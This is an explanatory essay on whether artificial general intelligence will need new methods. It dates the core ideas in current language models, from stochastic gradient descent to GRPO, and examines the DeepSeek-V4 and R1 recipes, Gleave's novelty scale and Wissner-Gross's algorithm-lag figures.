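# Will AGI be built with new methods? What the age of machine learning's core ideas says about timelines

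## What counts as a novel method

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Researchers disagree about when such a system will arrive and how it will work. Some expect the methods behind today's leading AI systems to be enough, given more computing power and a great deal of engineering. Others think AGI needs at least one idea that nobody has had yet. A core idea is a technique without which a system would fail or do much worse. Many of the core ideas in today's systems are several decades old, and some forecasters have tried to infer from their age whether the ideas behind AGI have already been published and how soon AGI will come.

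Whether AGI needs a new method affects how well forecasters can predict its arrival. If known methods suffice, progress depends mostly on chips, data, electricity and engineers, and forecasters can extrapolate from the budgets and trends for each. They can't predict the date of a discovery this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving within ten years if known methods suffice, and a 20% chance if somebody must first discover something. The overall probability is the average of the two, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each case is. A forecaster who is 80% sure that known methods suffice arrives at 52%, while one who is only 20% sure but agrees about everything else arrives at 28%.

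### AGI and timelines

Published definitions of AGI are similar to the one above but not identical. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) refers to "most cognitive work", while others refer to nearly all of it. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that the term has no universal definition, but says it typically means an AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides the score equally among ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a much higher bar, top-human-expert-dominating AI, which must match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills.

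OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that ties AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Whether AGI needs new methods depends partly on which definition is used. Current methods might produce a system that generates $100 billion in profits but remembers poorly. That system would pass the profit test but fail the psychological one, which counts memory among its ten abilities.

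A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, ideally a probability distribution over years and not a single date. People with short timelines believe that AGI will probably arrive within about ten years. Timelines can move a long way in months. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, describes how they shortened early in 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and how by the end of that year they had stretched out beyond where they stood before those models appeared. They then shortened again, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

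### How current systems learn

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number based on the sum. The weights store what the network has learned, including how to detect features that no programmer wrote by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a network that processes images, the early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into something like a face.

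Gradient descent is the procedure that finds the weights. The network processes an example, and a formula turns the error in its output into a single number, the loss. An algorithm called backpropagation then works back through the layers and calculates, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

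new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples.

Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it a correct answer to copy. The system tries something and receives a reward or a penalty, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Present systems usually still make these adjustments by gradient descent, with the reward used in place of the error.

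The transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Its distinctive part, attention, calculates for each word in a text how much every other word should count in interpreting it. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is usually a transformer trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then trained further to make it useful.

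"Current methods" means training neural networks by gradient descent with large amounts of data and compute, including reinforcement learning. Scaling means adding compute, data or parameters (mostly weights) while keeping the methods largely the same. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI built by extending current methods, without any fundamentally new understanding of intelligence.

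### A scale of novelty

The claim that AGI needs "something new" is vague, because it could mean a tweak to the training recipe or a science that does not exist yet. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), the transcript of an August interview, provides a usable scale of novelty. Gleave was then a doctoral student in AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of five researchers interviewed for a series, along with Christiano and Rohin Shah. Bergal explains in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (2020) that the interviewers chose people who were relatively optimistic about AI safety, so the five do not represent the field as a whole.

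Gleave gave a probability that AGI would come from methods at each of several distances from those of 2019.

| Distance from the methods of the day | What it allows | Gleave's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Small variant | The algorithms of 2019 with a few tricks and more compute | 10–20% |
| Comprehensible method | Anything a typical researcher of 2019 could read and understand in a PhD thesis, small variants included | 40–50% |
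| Radically different method | A deep theoretical insight, comparable to a whole new field of mathematics | about 50% |

The rows do not add up to 100% because the comprehensible methods include the small variants. At the middle of each range, small variants get about 15%, methods that differ more but are still comprehensible get roughly another 30%, and radically different methods get the rest. The figures confused one of the interviewers, and Gleave went over them again, remarking that the definitions were "all quite fuzzy".

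Gleave allowed the middle category to include completely different algorithms. He said AGI might not use backpropagation or gradient descent, and might instead use something about as different from them as evolutionary algorithms are. (An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a population of candidate solutions, keeps the ones that score best and repeats, without needing gradients.) Such an AGI would fall outside current methods but still count as comprehensible.

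A method that today's researchers could understand may still take decades to discover. Gleave thought it plausible that someone in the 1970s could have followed a thesis describing deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) and deep reinforcement learning. He concluded that the field had advanced through simple algorithms and a lot of compute, without much new theory. But a forecaster in the 1970s who correctly expected "nothing a researcher today couldn't understand" would still have had to wait some forty years for the deep learning boom of the 2010s. Only the small-variant category comes close to the easy case for forecasters, in which the remaining work is compute and engineering, and Gleave gave that category the least weight.

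His doubts began with what the systems of 2019 could not do. They had no good solution to memory. They could hardly transfer what they learned from one task to another, or from a simulator to a physical robot, and they needed far more examples than a person does. He expected each of these problems to take a lot of separate research and saw no single trick that would solve them all. Progress on them has since been uneven. He also thought deep learning was advancing more slowly than in 2012 and 2013. Image classifiers beat people on the standard test set but failed on ordinary phone photographs. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, had succeeded largely by using huge amounts of compute, and he did not see how the same approach would work in much more complicated environments without far more compute or major insights.

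Gleave also argued from history. AI research had gone through symbolic AI, then expert systems, then Bayesian methods, and each had its period of enthusiasm. He said it would be "sort of surprising" if the current method turned out to be the right one. He gave little weight to how many researchers were working on deep learning, because researchers follow fashion and most of them wanted useful applications, not AGI.

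This argument from fashions is weaker than it looks. The earlier approaches failed to reach AGI, but they had a tiny fraction of the compute, and neural networks were once unfashionable too. Past failures are a fair reason to start by expecting a typical approach to fail, but they are much weaker evidence about an approach that has already gone further than its predecessors.

Gleave had reasons on the other side too. OpenAI had just raised a billion dollars and DeepMind was spending heavily, both with the stated aim of building AGI, and he thought people neglected how much that could speed up progress (he also warned that the funding would end if AI did not start to earn money). OpenAI Five had surprised him because PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, worked on Dota when given enough compute. He said that perhaps no deep insight was required, and he found it "somewhat plausible"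 that 10,000 times more compute would help a lot with the obstacles on his list. He also accepted that scaling up current techniques might be sensible work even for someone who doubted they would be enough, because nobody can force the insight needed for a wholly new way of doing AI.

These are one person's spoken estimates, with round numbers and wide ranges, and they are now useful mainly for the distinctions they draw. By late 2025 Gleave was running the safety organisation FAR.AI, and in The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety* he discussed why language models do not keep learning on the job as a new employee does. The problem did not seem fundamental to him. He expected incremental engineering to produce something fairly strong, though he still thought the largest single jump would probably come from some change of architecture. On the 2019 scale, his emphasis had moved towards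 small variants, but his median for AI that could do everything a medium-sized company does was still about 14 years away.

Another way to measure novelty is by descent. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges the history of language models as an evolutionary tree, from the neural networks of the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 and the transformer in 2017 to the reasoning models of 2024. The measure is how far back AGI and today's chatbots will share an ancestor. This helps to place people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is a well-known sceptic about language models, yet according to the essay he thinks the first AGI may well be a form of deep learning. His branch splits off at the transformer, and on Gleave's scale his position is probably a comprehensible method, well short of a radically different one.

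### Old parts in a new combination

Whether reasoning models count as a novel method depends heavily on the level at which someone judges them. These are language models that write out intermediate steps, often thousands of words long, before giving an answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024 and published little about how it worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek then described its own method in detail.

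DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from an existing language model and trained it on problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer can check. For each problem the model produced 16 attempts. A simple program gave each attempt a reward for a correct final answer, and another of equal weight for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the other 15:

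advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25, ignoring the format reward. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Gradient descent makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The model saw no human-written worked solutions at this stage, but its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. Its answers also grew steadily longer as it began to check its work and try alternatives.

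Judged by its parts, the DeepSeek recipe was hardly a new method. The base model was a transformer. The training algorithm, GRPO, dates from 2024 and is a simplification of PPO that uses less compute. PPO is the 2017 algorithm that had surprised Gleave in Dota. He described the small-variant case as one where we basically have the right algorithms already and need only some tricks and more compute, and the DeepSeek recipe fits that description well. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* goes further back, to the policy-gradient methods of 1992, and argues that the mechanisms behind every big advance in language models existed by the 1990s.

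The same essay, however, lists reasoning as one of only four breakthroughs in the field. According to the essay, the source of the learning signal was new, because models could now learn at scale from verifiers, such as calculators and compilers, that check answers automatically. Astral Codex Ten also lists reasoning models separately among the landmark discoveries. Forecasters' timelines swung in response, as Wiblin describes, but that is weaker evidence of a new idea than it seems, since people can be surprised by how well an old idea works.

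The disagreement is about whether a new combination of old parts is itself a new idea. Either answer, applied strictly, makes it useless to ask whether AGI will be built with new methods. If every new combination counts, AGI will certainly use a novel method, because no existing system is AGI and something will have to change. If no combination counts, almost nothing since the 1990s has been new, and AGI could use only "known ideas" and still depend on problems that take decades to solve.

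It is more useful to ask what was needed to get from the existing parts to the result. For DeepSeek, some of it was scale. If the base model had got all 16 attempts at a question wrong, they would all have earned the same accuracy reward, their differences from the average would have been zero, and training would have had no correct answers to reinforce. The method therefore needs a model that is already right some of the time, and forecasters can at least try to project when models will reach that point. But DeepSeek-AI also left out human worked solutions, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explores, and it had to run the training to find out. Trends in compute don't predict when a team will try an idea like this or whether it will work.

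Looking for steps of this kind still takes much less work than looking for a new theory. A laboratory with a strong model can test one in weeks, and many laboratories are looking at once. Forecasters will expect too long a wait if they class these steps with Gleave's radically different methods, and will be too confident about the date if they class them as engineering.

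## How old the ideas in today's AI systems are

The parts of a leading language model range in age from a few months to about 75 years. Open-weight models are the easiest to examine because their developers release the weights and often publish a long report on the design. DeepSeek, whose reasoning recipe appears above, documented its 2026 model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek estimated that its reasoning was about three to six months behind that of the best closed models, which is close enough to make it a useful example.

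### Inside a 2026 model

V4-Pro cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. The lists pass through 61 layers. In each layer, an attention step gathers information from earlier tokens, and a second network then processes each token separately. The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

This is the transformer design of 2017, and attention is three years older. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio published it in 2014 for machine translation. The translation networks of the time squeezed a whole sentence into one fixed list of numbers before translating it, and attention let them look back at individual words. In the transformer, each token produces a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. The layer compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier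 token, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and combines the values in those proportions:

output = weight₁ × value₁ + weight₂ × value₂ + …

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length of the text, so it takes a great deal of computation to process the million tokens that V4 can take in. DeepSeek uses a new method to reduce this. Some layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry and read only the 1,024 highest-scoring entries, while the others merge every 128 tokens and read all the resulting entries. For a text of a million tokens, the first kind of layer reads 1,024 of about 250,000 entries, and the second kind reads about 7,800.

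In each layer of V4-Pro, attention is followed by a mixture of experts. The layer holds 384 small networks, called experts, and a router picks 6 of them for each token. One more expert processes every token. The model therefore uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, about 3%, for each token. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published the idea in 1991, using a gating network to divide a task among a few small networks. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues showed how to put thousands of experts into a language model and run only a few at a time.

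Very deep networks used to get worse as they gained layers. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues largely fixed this with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, so that the layer only has to learn a correction:

output = input + correction

V4 carries four parallel running totals through the network instead of one, and learns how to mix them at each layer. DeepSeek found that an earlier version of this mixing often made training unstable in networks with many layers. To keep signals from growing out of control, it now constrains the mixing with a procedure that Richard Sinkhorn and Paul Knopp published in 1967.

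Training starts with next-token prediction on 33 trillion tokens of text and code. Backpropagation calculates the slopes, and an optimizer sets how far to move each weight. The basic procedure, stochastic gradient descent, goes back to 1951, when Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro showed how to approach a solution by taking small steps based on noisy measurements. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, gives every weight its own step size based on how large its recent slopes were. DeepSeek keeps a version of Adam for a few components but trains most of V4 with Muon, an optimizer from 2024. Muon adjusts a whole grid of weights together and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. It also uses a form of momentum that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983.

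DeepSeek then trains separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other areas, using the GRPO algorithm. GRPO descends from REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992:

weight change = step size × (reward − baseline) × slope of the log-probability of the action

An action that earns more reward than the baseline becomes more likely. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline, as in DeepSeek's earlier reasoning recipe, and limits how much one update can change the model. Once the specialists are trained, a single model learns from more than ten of them. It writes its own answers, and at every token it shifts its probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist.

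For tasks that no program can check, developers have usually relied on human preferences. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of short clips of simulated robots and video games. They trained a network to predict which clip people would prefer and used its predictions as the reward. DeepSeek has dropped the conventional separate reward network. Instead, its V4 model grades answers to these tasks against written criteria, and learns to grade from a small set of human annotations.

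Reasoning in words is a newer idea. Jason Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that large models solve more problems when the prompt includes examples with the intermediate steps written out, a technique they called chain-of-thought prompting. V4 learns to write such steps during training, though its highest-effort mode still adds an instruction to reason as thoroughly as possible.

Other open models share much of this design. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) treats DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 as variants of one design. Mistral (2026) lists Mistral Large 4, released in November, as a mixture of experts too, with 52 billion of its 1.05 trillion parameters active.

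Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, departs further from the 2017 transformer. In the launch announcement, Kimi (2026) presents two main changes to the architecture. The first replaces the running total of residual connections with a form of attention, so that each layer can give different weights to the outputs of earlier layers instead of receiving their uniform sum. The second is a kind of attention that needs less computation. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 69 of K3's 93 layers use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with every token, so the computation needed to process the next token does not grow with the length of the text. The remaining 24 layers can still draw on the whole text.

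### The ages of eleven ideas

The table dates each idea by its best-known first paper. For backpropagation, that is the 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, and for GRPO, it is DeepSeek's 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning.

| Idea | First published | Age in 2026 | Place in DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 1951 | 75 | Underlies all the training |
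| Backpropagation | 1986 | 40 | Calculates the slopes |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 35 | In every layer |
| REINFORCE policy gradient | 1992 | 34 | Ancestor of GRPO |
| Attention | 2014 | 12 | In every layer, mostly in compressed forms |
| Adam optimizer | 2014 | 12 | Trains a few components |
| Residual connections | 2015 | 11 | Widened to four streams |
| Transformer | 2017 | 9 | The overall design |
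| Learning from human preferences (deep networks) | 2017 | 9 | Replaced in part by self-grading |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 2022 | 4 | Mostly moved from the prompt into training |
| Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) | 2024 | 2 | Trains the specialists |

The median age is 12 years. The mean is 22, because a few very old ideas pull it up. Four ideas are at least 34 years old and the other seven are 12 or younger. Nothing on the list dates from 1993 through 2013, so the median can jump by decades if one or two dates change. Researchers did build the first neural language models in that period, and they developed much of the practice of training networks on graphics chips.

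The four oldest ideas are also the ones DeepSeek has the least reason to replace, partly because they are so general. Many different optimizers count as stochastic gradient descent, so DeepSeek can keep using that idea while it phases out one particular optimizer, Adam. In V4, DeepSeek still used Adam to train the large tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. Later the same year, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it trained those tables with another method and kept Adam for little more than biases, scaling factors and the weights of normalization layers.

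### What counts as the first publication

Even recent ideas can have several dates. For the same version of Adam, one of DeepSeek's two 2026 reports cites the 2017 preprint and the other cites the 2019 conference paper. For GRPO, *DeepSeek-V4* cites the 2025 paper that made it famous, although DeepSeek introduced it a year earlier. Differences of a year or two have little effect on a median age of 12 years, but the disputes over older ideas involve decades.

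Backpropagation has at least four plausible dates of origin. Seppo Linnainmaa, a master's student in Helsinki, published the core calculation in 1970. To study how rounding errors build up in a long computation, he worked backwards from the result to find how much each intermediate step had contributed. The same mathematics is used to train neural networks, but he did not apply it to one. Paul Werbos developed a similar method in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard and published an application to neural networks in 1982. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their work on backpropagation in 1986. In one of their examples, a network learned facts about the members of two invented families, and some of its internal units came to represent features such as nationality and generation, although the input did not label these features.

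Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose research group developed an influential memory network called the LSTM in the 1990s, has campaigned for years for the earliest authors to get more credit. His *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) names Linnainmaa as the originator of backpropagation. He also accuses Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, of failing to credit earlier work, including his own.

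Hinton answered in 2020 that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He said that Rumelhart had reinvented it without knowing the earlier work, and accepted that they had failed to cite people they should have. He claimed credit for showing clearly that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, which made it popular. In a 2022 interview with ZDNet, LeCun called it ridiculous to give all the credit to whoever had an idea first. He described a series of steps from having an idea to getting it to work on a toy problem, then getting it to work on a real one, explaining it and deploying it.

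Schmidhuber has the better case on citation. A scientist who rediscovers something should credit the earlier discoverer after learning about it, however obscure the original. But a forecaster needs to know when researchers had a method in a form they could build on. Neural network researchers did not get that from Linnainmaa's thesis in 1970, and Rumelhart had to invent the method again.

Dating an idea strictly by its first statement also gives no clear point at which to stop tracing it back. Backpropagation is an efficient way of applying the chain rule of calculus, and Schmidhuber's history begins with Leibniz, who wrote about the chain rule in 1676.

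For all the argument about backpropagation, its date makes no difference to the median. It sits in the older half of the list whether its age is 40 or 56. Schmidhuber's claims about attention matter far more. In 1991 he described a system in which one network continually rewrites the weights of another. It stores each item by adding the product of a key and a value to a memory, and it reads the memory with a query. Written out, the result is

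output = (key₁ · query) × value₁ + (key₂ · query) × value₂ + …

The dot stands for a score of how well a key matches the query. This is the attention formula above, except that the weights need not be positive or add up to 1. Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber set out the equivalence with linear attention in 2021. If the 1991 paper counts as the first publication of both attention and the transformer, the age in two rows of the table becomes 35, and the median rises from 12 to 34.

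The mathematical resemblance is real and has become more relevant since 2017. The original transformer used the normalized weights that Schmidhuber's system lacked. Most layers of Kimi K3 use linear attention, in a version that corrects old entries in the memory as well as adding new ones. Its use of linear attention makes K3 closer to the 1991 design than the 2017 transformer was. Even so, 1991 is a poor date for the transformer. The 2017 paper described a complete architecture that trained efficiently on many chips at once and beat the best translation systems. Nobody could have worked that out from the 1991 paper, and the transformer's designers built on the attention mechanism of 2014.

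Residual connections raise a similar problem. Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber published highway networks in May 2015, seven months before the residual network paper by Kaiming He and colleagues. A highway network also passes a layer's input forward, but through a gate that learns how much to let past. Schmidhuber describes the residual network as a highway network with its gates always open, and he traces the principle to a 1991 thesis by his student Sepp Hochreiter. Kaiming He and colleagues cited highway networks but noted that these had not shown gains in accuracy at depths of over 100 layers, whereas their own network had 152. Choosing between the two 2015 papers hardly changes the age of the idea, but tracing it to Hochreiter's thesis would make it 24 years older.

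The median age is 35 years if each idea is dated by its earliest claimed statement, which means 1970 for backpropagation and 1991 for attention, residual connections and the transformer. The median is lower if each idea is dated by its first success on a large and difficult task. This rule moves mixture of experts to 2017, when Shazeer's team used it for language modelling and translation, and REINFORCE to about 2016, when DeepMind used a policy gradient of this kind in AlphaGo, its Go-playing system. Dating by wide use in language models lowers the median further, to at most 8 years, because six of the eleven ideas became common there in 2018 or later: the transformer, mixture of experts, policy gradients, human preferences, chain of thought and GRPO.

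| Dating rule | Median age in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Earliest claimed statement | 35 |
| Best-known first paper | 12 |
| First success on a large task | about 10 |
| Wide use in language models | 8 or less |

Dating an idea by its best-known paper is a reasonable default for forecasting, since that paper usually marks when many researchers could start using the idea. But this rule favors famous work over earlier, lesser-known work, so it tends to give later dates. The Freethink essay's claim that the mechanisms behind every big advance existed by the 1990s also depends on the choice of rule. It holds for only four of the eleven ideas if they are dated by their best-known papers, and for seven if Schmidhuber's dates are used.

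### Which ideas make the list

The table includes only ideas that succeeded, because it starts from today's models and works backwards. Neural network researchers around 1990 were also enthusiastic about Hopfield networks, Boltzmann machines and self-organizing maps, and V4 contains none of them. So the table doesn't show how likely an idea from 1990 was to end up in a frontier model. Estimating that would require listing the ideas in journals from 1990, regardless of their later success, and checking which ones ended up in frontier models.

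A list drawn up in hindsight also leaves out ideas that are too recent to be famous. During V4's training, the loss kept jumping suddenly, and going back to an earlier checkpoint did not stop the jumps from recurring. DeepSeek found two remedies. One chooses the experts for each token using a slightly older copy of the model's weights, and the other caps extreme values inside the experts. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why either works. If V4 could not have finished training without them, they are core ideas in the sense used here, but few people would list them beside backpropagation. DeepSeek's summary of what is new in V4 has four main items: two forms of compressed attention, the constrained mixing of residual streams, and the Muon optimizer. Adding all four to the table, with the first three counted as new in 2026 and Muon as two years old, lowers the median age from 12 years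 to 9.

The list also leaves out some old ideas. Next-token prediction is not among the eleven, although Claude Shannon was already generating text from the statistics of letters and words in 1948. It is probably missing because it is so familiar that people no longer think of it as a technique.

A part's age depends even more on how broadly it is described than on which part is chosen. V4.1-Flash's optimizer can accurately be described as stochastic gradient descent, which is 75 years old, as a method that uses Nesterov momentum, which is 43, or as Muon, which is 2. A more exact description is a version of Muon that treats each attention head (one of the parallel units within an attention layer) separately. That version reached frontier models only in 2026, in GLM-5, Kimi K3 and V4.1-Flash. Attention can likewise be 12 years old or brand new, depending on how broadly it is described.

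The eleven ideas mix these levels. Stochastic gradient descent covers thousands of possible algorithms, while GRPO is a single algorithm. The broad entries tend to be older than the specific ones, so part of the pattern in the table comes from how people name things. Replacing GRPO with "reinforcement learning" would add decades to its age without changing the model. A fairer comparison would hold the level constant, for instance by listing only algorithms that a programmer could implement from the original paper without further design decisions. That would probably exclude mixture of experts in its 1991 form, since V4's version required a great deal of later work on routing and on spreading tokens evenly among the experts.

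Developers also differ in what they call new. DeepSeek writes that the later stages of training for V4.1-Flash involved "no algorithmic innovation", and that all the substantive changes in those stages were to the data, the tasks and the scale. *GLM-5* (2026), on another Chinese open-weight model, claims novel reinforcement learning algorithms that let training continue while the model is still working through long tasks. A company launching a product has good reason to call its methods new, so DeepSeek's modest description is the more credible of the two. But the two companies may simply mean different things by "new".

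All of this evidence comes from developers who publish. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one that turns input text into output text by a hidden procedure, and most of the strongest systems fit that definition. According to the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are both closed. Their lead could come from more compute, better data, or ideas that Anthropic and OpenAI have kept secret, and published reports aren't enough to tell which. Secret ideas are more likely to be recent than old, so the methods in the best systems are probably somewhat newer on average than the table suggests.

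The gap between open and closed models puts a loose limit on how much secret ideas can matter. If closed laboratories depended on a method that outsiders could neither guess nor replace, open models should be falling far behind, but DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the closed models by months. The limit is loose because outsiders can learn a lot about methods that haven't been published. For example, DeepSeek published its method for building reasoning models about four months after OpenAI released o1. Knowing that something works saves a laboratory much of the search, even if it has to find the method itself.

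## How long ideas waited, and what their age says about the future

Backpropagation is 40 years old, counting from its best-known paper. Its value became clear after about 26 years, in 2012, when a deep neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition competition and such networks took off. An idea's lag is the number of years between its first publication and the achievement that showed its value. If lags are usually long, the ideas that AGI needs may already be in the literature.

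### Six achievements

In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 essay for the science website Edge, Alexander Wissner-Gross worked out how long before each of six famous achievements the key algorithm had been published and the key dataset had become available. The publication years in the table follow from these lags.

| Achievement | Key algorithm | Lag (years) | Key dataset | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
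| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 1984 | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts, 1991 | 3 |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search, 1983 | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games, 1991 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation, 1988 | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, 2005 | 0 |
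| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 1991 | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and elsewhere, 2010 | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet classifies objects at near-human level, 2014 | Convolutional network, 1989 | 25 | ImageNet, 2010 | 4 |
| DeepMind's system matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 1992 | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, 2013 | 2 |

(A convolutional network looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much future reward each action will bring.)

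The algorithm lags total 109 years and average 18.2, while the dataset lags total 16 years and average 2.7. Wissner-Gross correctly reported averages of about 18 years and less than 3, but the ratio he gave as about six is closer to seven when calculated from the unrounded averages. He inferred that a shortage of good data may have held AI back more than a shortage of algorithms. On this view, the key algorithms often lie unused in old papers until a large dataset becomes available.

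The 1994 entry is doubtful, because a system trained largely on recordings of people reading newspaper articles aloud is unlikely to have reached human-level recognition of spontaneous speech. Leaving it out changes the averages only slightly, to 19.8 and 2.6 years.

A more serious problem is that Wissner-Gross dated algorithms and data by different rules. He counted from the first publication of each algorithm, although most of the systems used a later variant. For Watson's documents, he counted from their latest update, the year before the contest. Counting from Wikipedia's first appearance in 2001 would give ten years instead of one. GoogLeNet's particular network was new in 2014, so its lag would be zero under the rule he used for Watson's data. Part of the gap between 18 years and 3 therefore comes from the way he measured it.

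A recent dataset doesn't prove that data was the obstacle, either. Google gathered its translation text in the year of the result, but a company about to train a large translation system would collect fresh text whether or not a lack of data had been holding it back.

All six algorithms date from between 1983 and 1992, while the achievements run from 1994 to 2015, so the lags grow almost steadily, from 10 years for the first achievement to 25 and 23 for the last two. If ideas took about 18 years to mature, the later achievements should have used newer algorithms. The figures fit better with researchers drawing on a stock of ideas from one productive decade as the other things they needed became available.

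Wissner-Gross also thought the algorithms and hardware might already exist for machines that, within a few years and with the right data, could write long creative works, complete standardised exams or even pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to it. Language models were passing professional exams by 2023, but they were transformers, which Google introduced in 2017, a year after the essay. The forecast was more accurate about what machines would soon do than about whether the ideas behind them already existed.

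The Freethink essay suggests that without transformers, researchers might have settled for LSTMs or for state-space models, another kind of network that can process text. It describes a team that spent about a year adjusting a state-space model in hundreds of ways, until it roughly matched a transformer trained on the same data. This is some evidence that the transformer was replaceable. But the team already knew what performance to aim for and that it was possible. Researchers in 2016 had no such target and might have taken much longer to find the substitute.

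### What happened after 2016

Language models had shorter lags than the 18-year average. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, three years after the transformer, and ChatGPT in November 2022, five years after it. ChatGPT also relied on learning from human preferences, which also took five years if we count from the 2017 paper on robots and video games. These lags are all shorter than the shortest algorithm lag in Wissner-Gross's table.

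The lag for reasoning models depends on which idea you count from. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, drew on both policy gradients, which date from 1992, and chain-of-thought prompting, which dates from 2022. Counting from policy gradients gives a lag of 32 years, longer than any of Wissner-Gross's six, while counting from chain-of-thought prompting gives two years. Wissner-Gross named only one algorithm per achievement, usually an old one. His average lag would have been much shorter if he had named the most recent idea each system needed.

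Whether known ideas are enough for AGI depends on the most recent idea it requires, because nobody can build the system until that idea appears, however old the others are. In 2016, a forecaster could have traced most of the ideas behind ChatGPT back decades, but the transformer wasn't introduced until 2017.

Freethink connects each of its four breakthroughs with a new source of data: ImageNet for image recognition, the web for transformers, human judgements for chatbots, and automatic verifiers for reasoning. "New" here means used at scale for the first time. The web was about 25 years old when the transformer appeared, and compilers, which can act as automatic verifiers, are much older than the web. Both sources had long been available, but researchers lacked a good enough way to use them, which is the opposite of Wissner-Gross's account. With verifiers, part of what researchers lacked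 was a language model that already solved some of the problems.

The essay nevertheless predicts that the next big advance will come from an untapped source of data, such as robots or the roughly 500 hours of video that people upload to YouTube every minute. It adds that learning from all that video will first require more efficient models or more powerful computers. So even if data is as important as the essay argues, the date of the advance depends partly on hardware.

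### Why ideas wait

Sara Hooker, then at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) to describe how an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. An idea that loses looks like a failure, and researchers may drop it for decades.

Neural networks are her main example. Training one consists largely of multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor is good at carrying out complicated instructions one after another, but these multiplications need data faster than it can fetch it from memory. The work splits easily into many small calculations that can run at the same time, which is what graphics processing units (GPUs) are built to do. Chipmakers had developed GPUs for video games and animation, and in the 2000s researchers began using them to train neural networks. In 2012 Google used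 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

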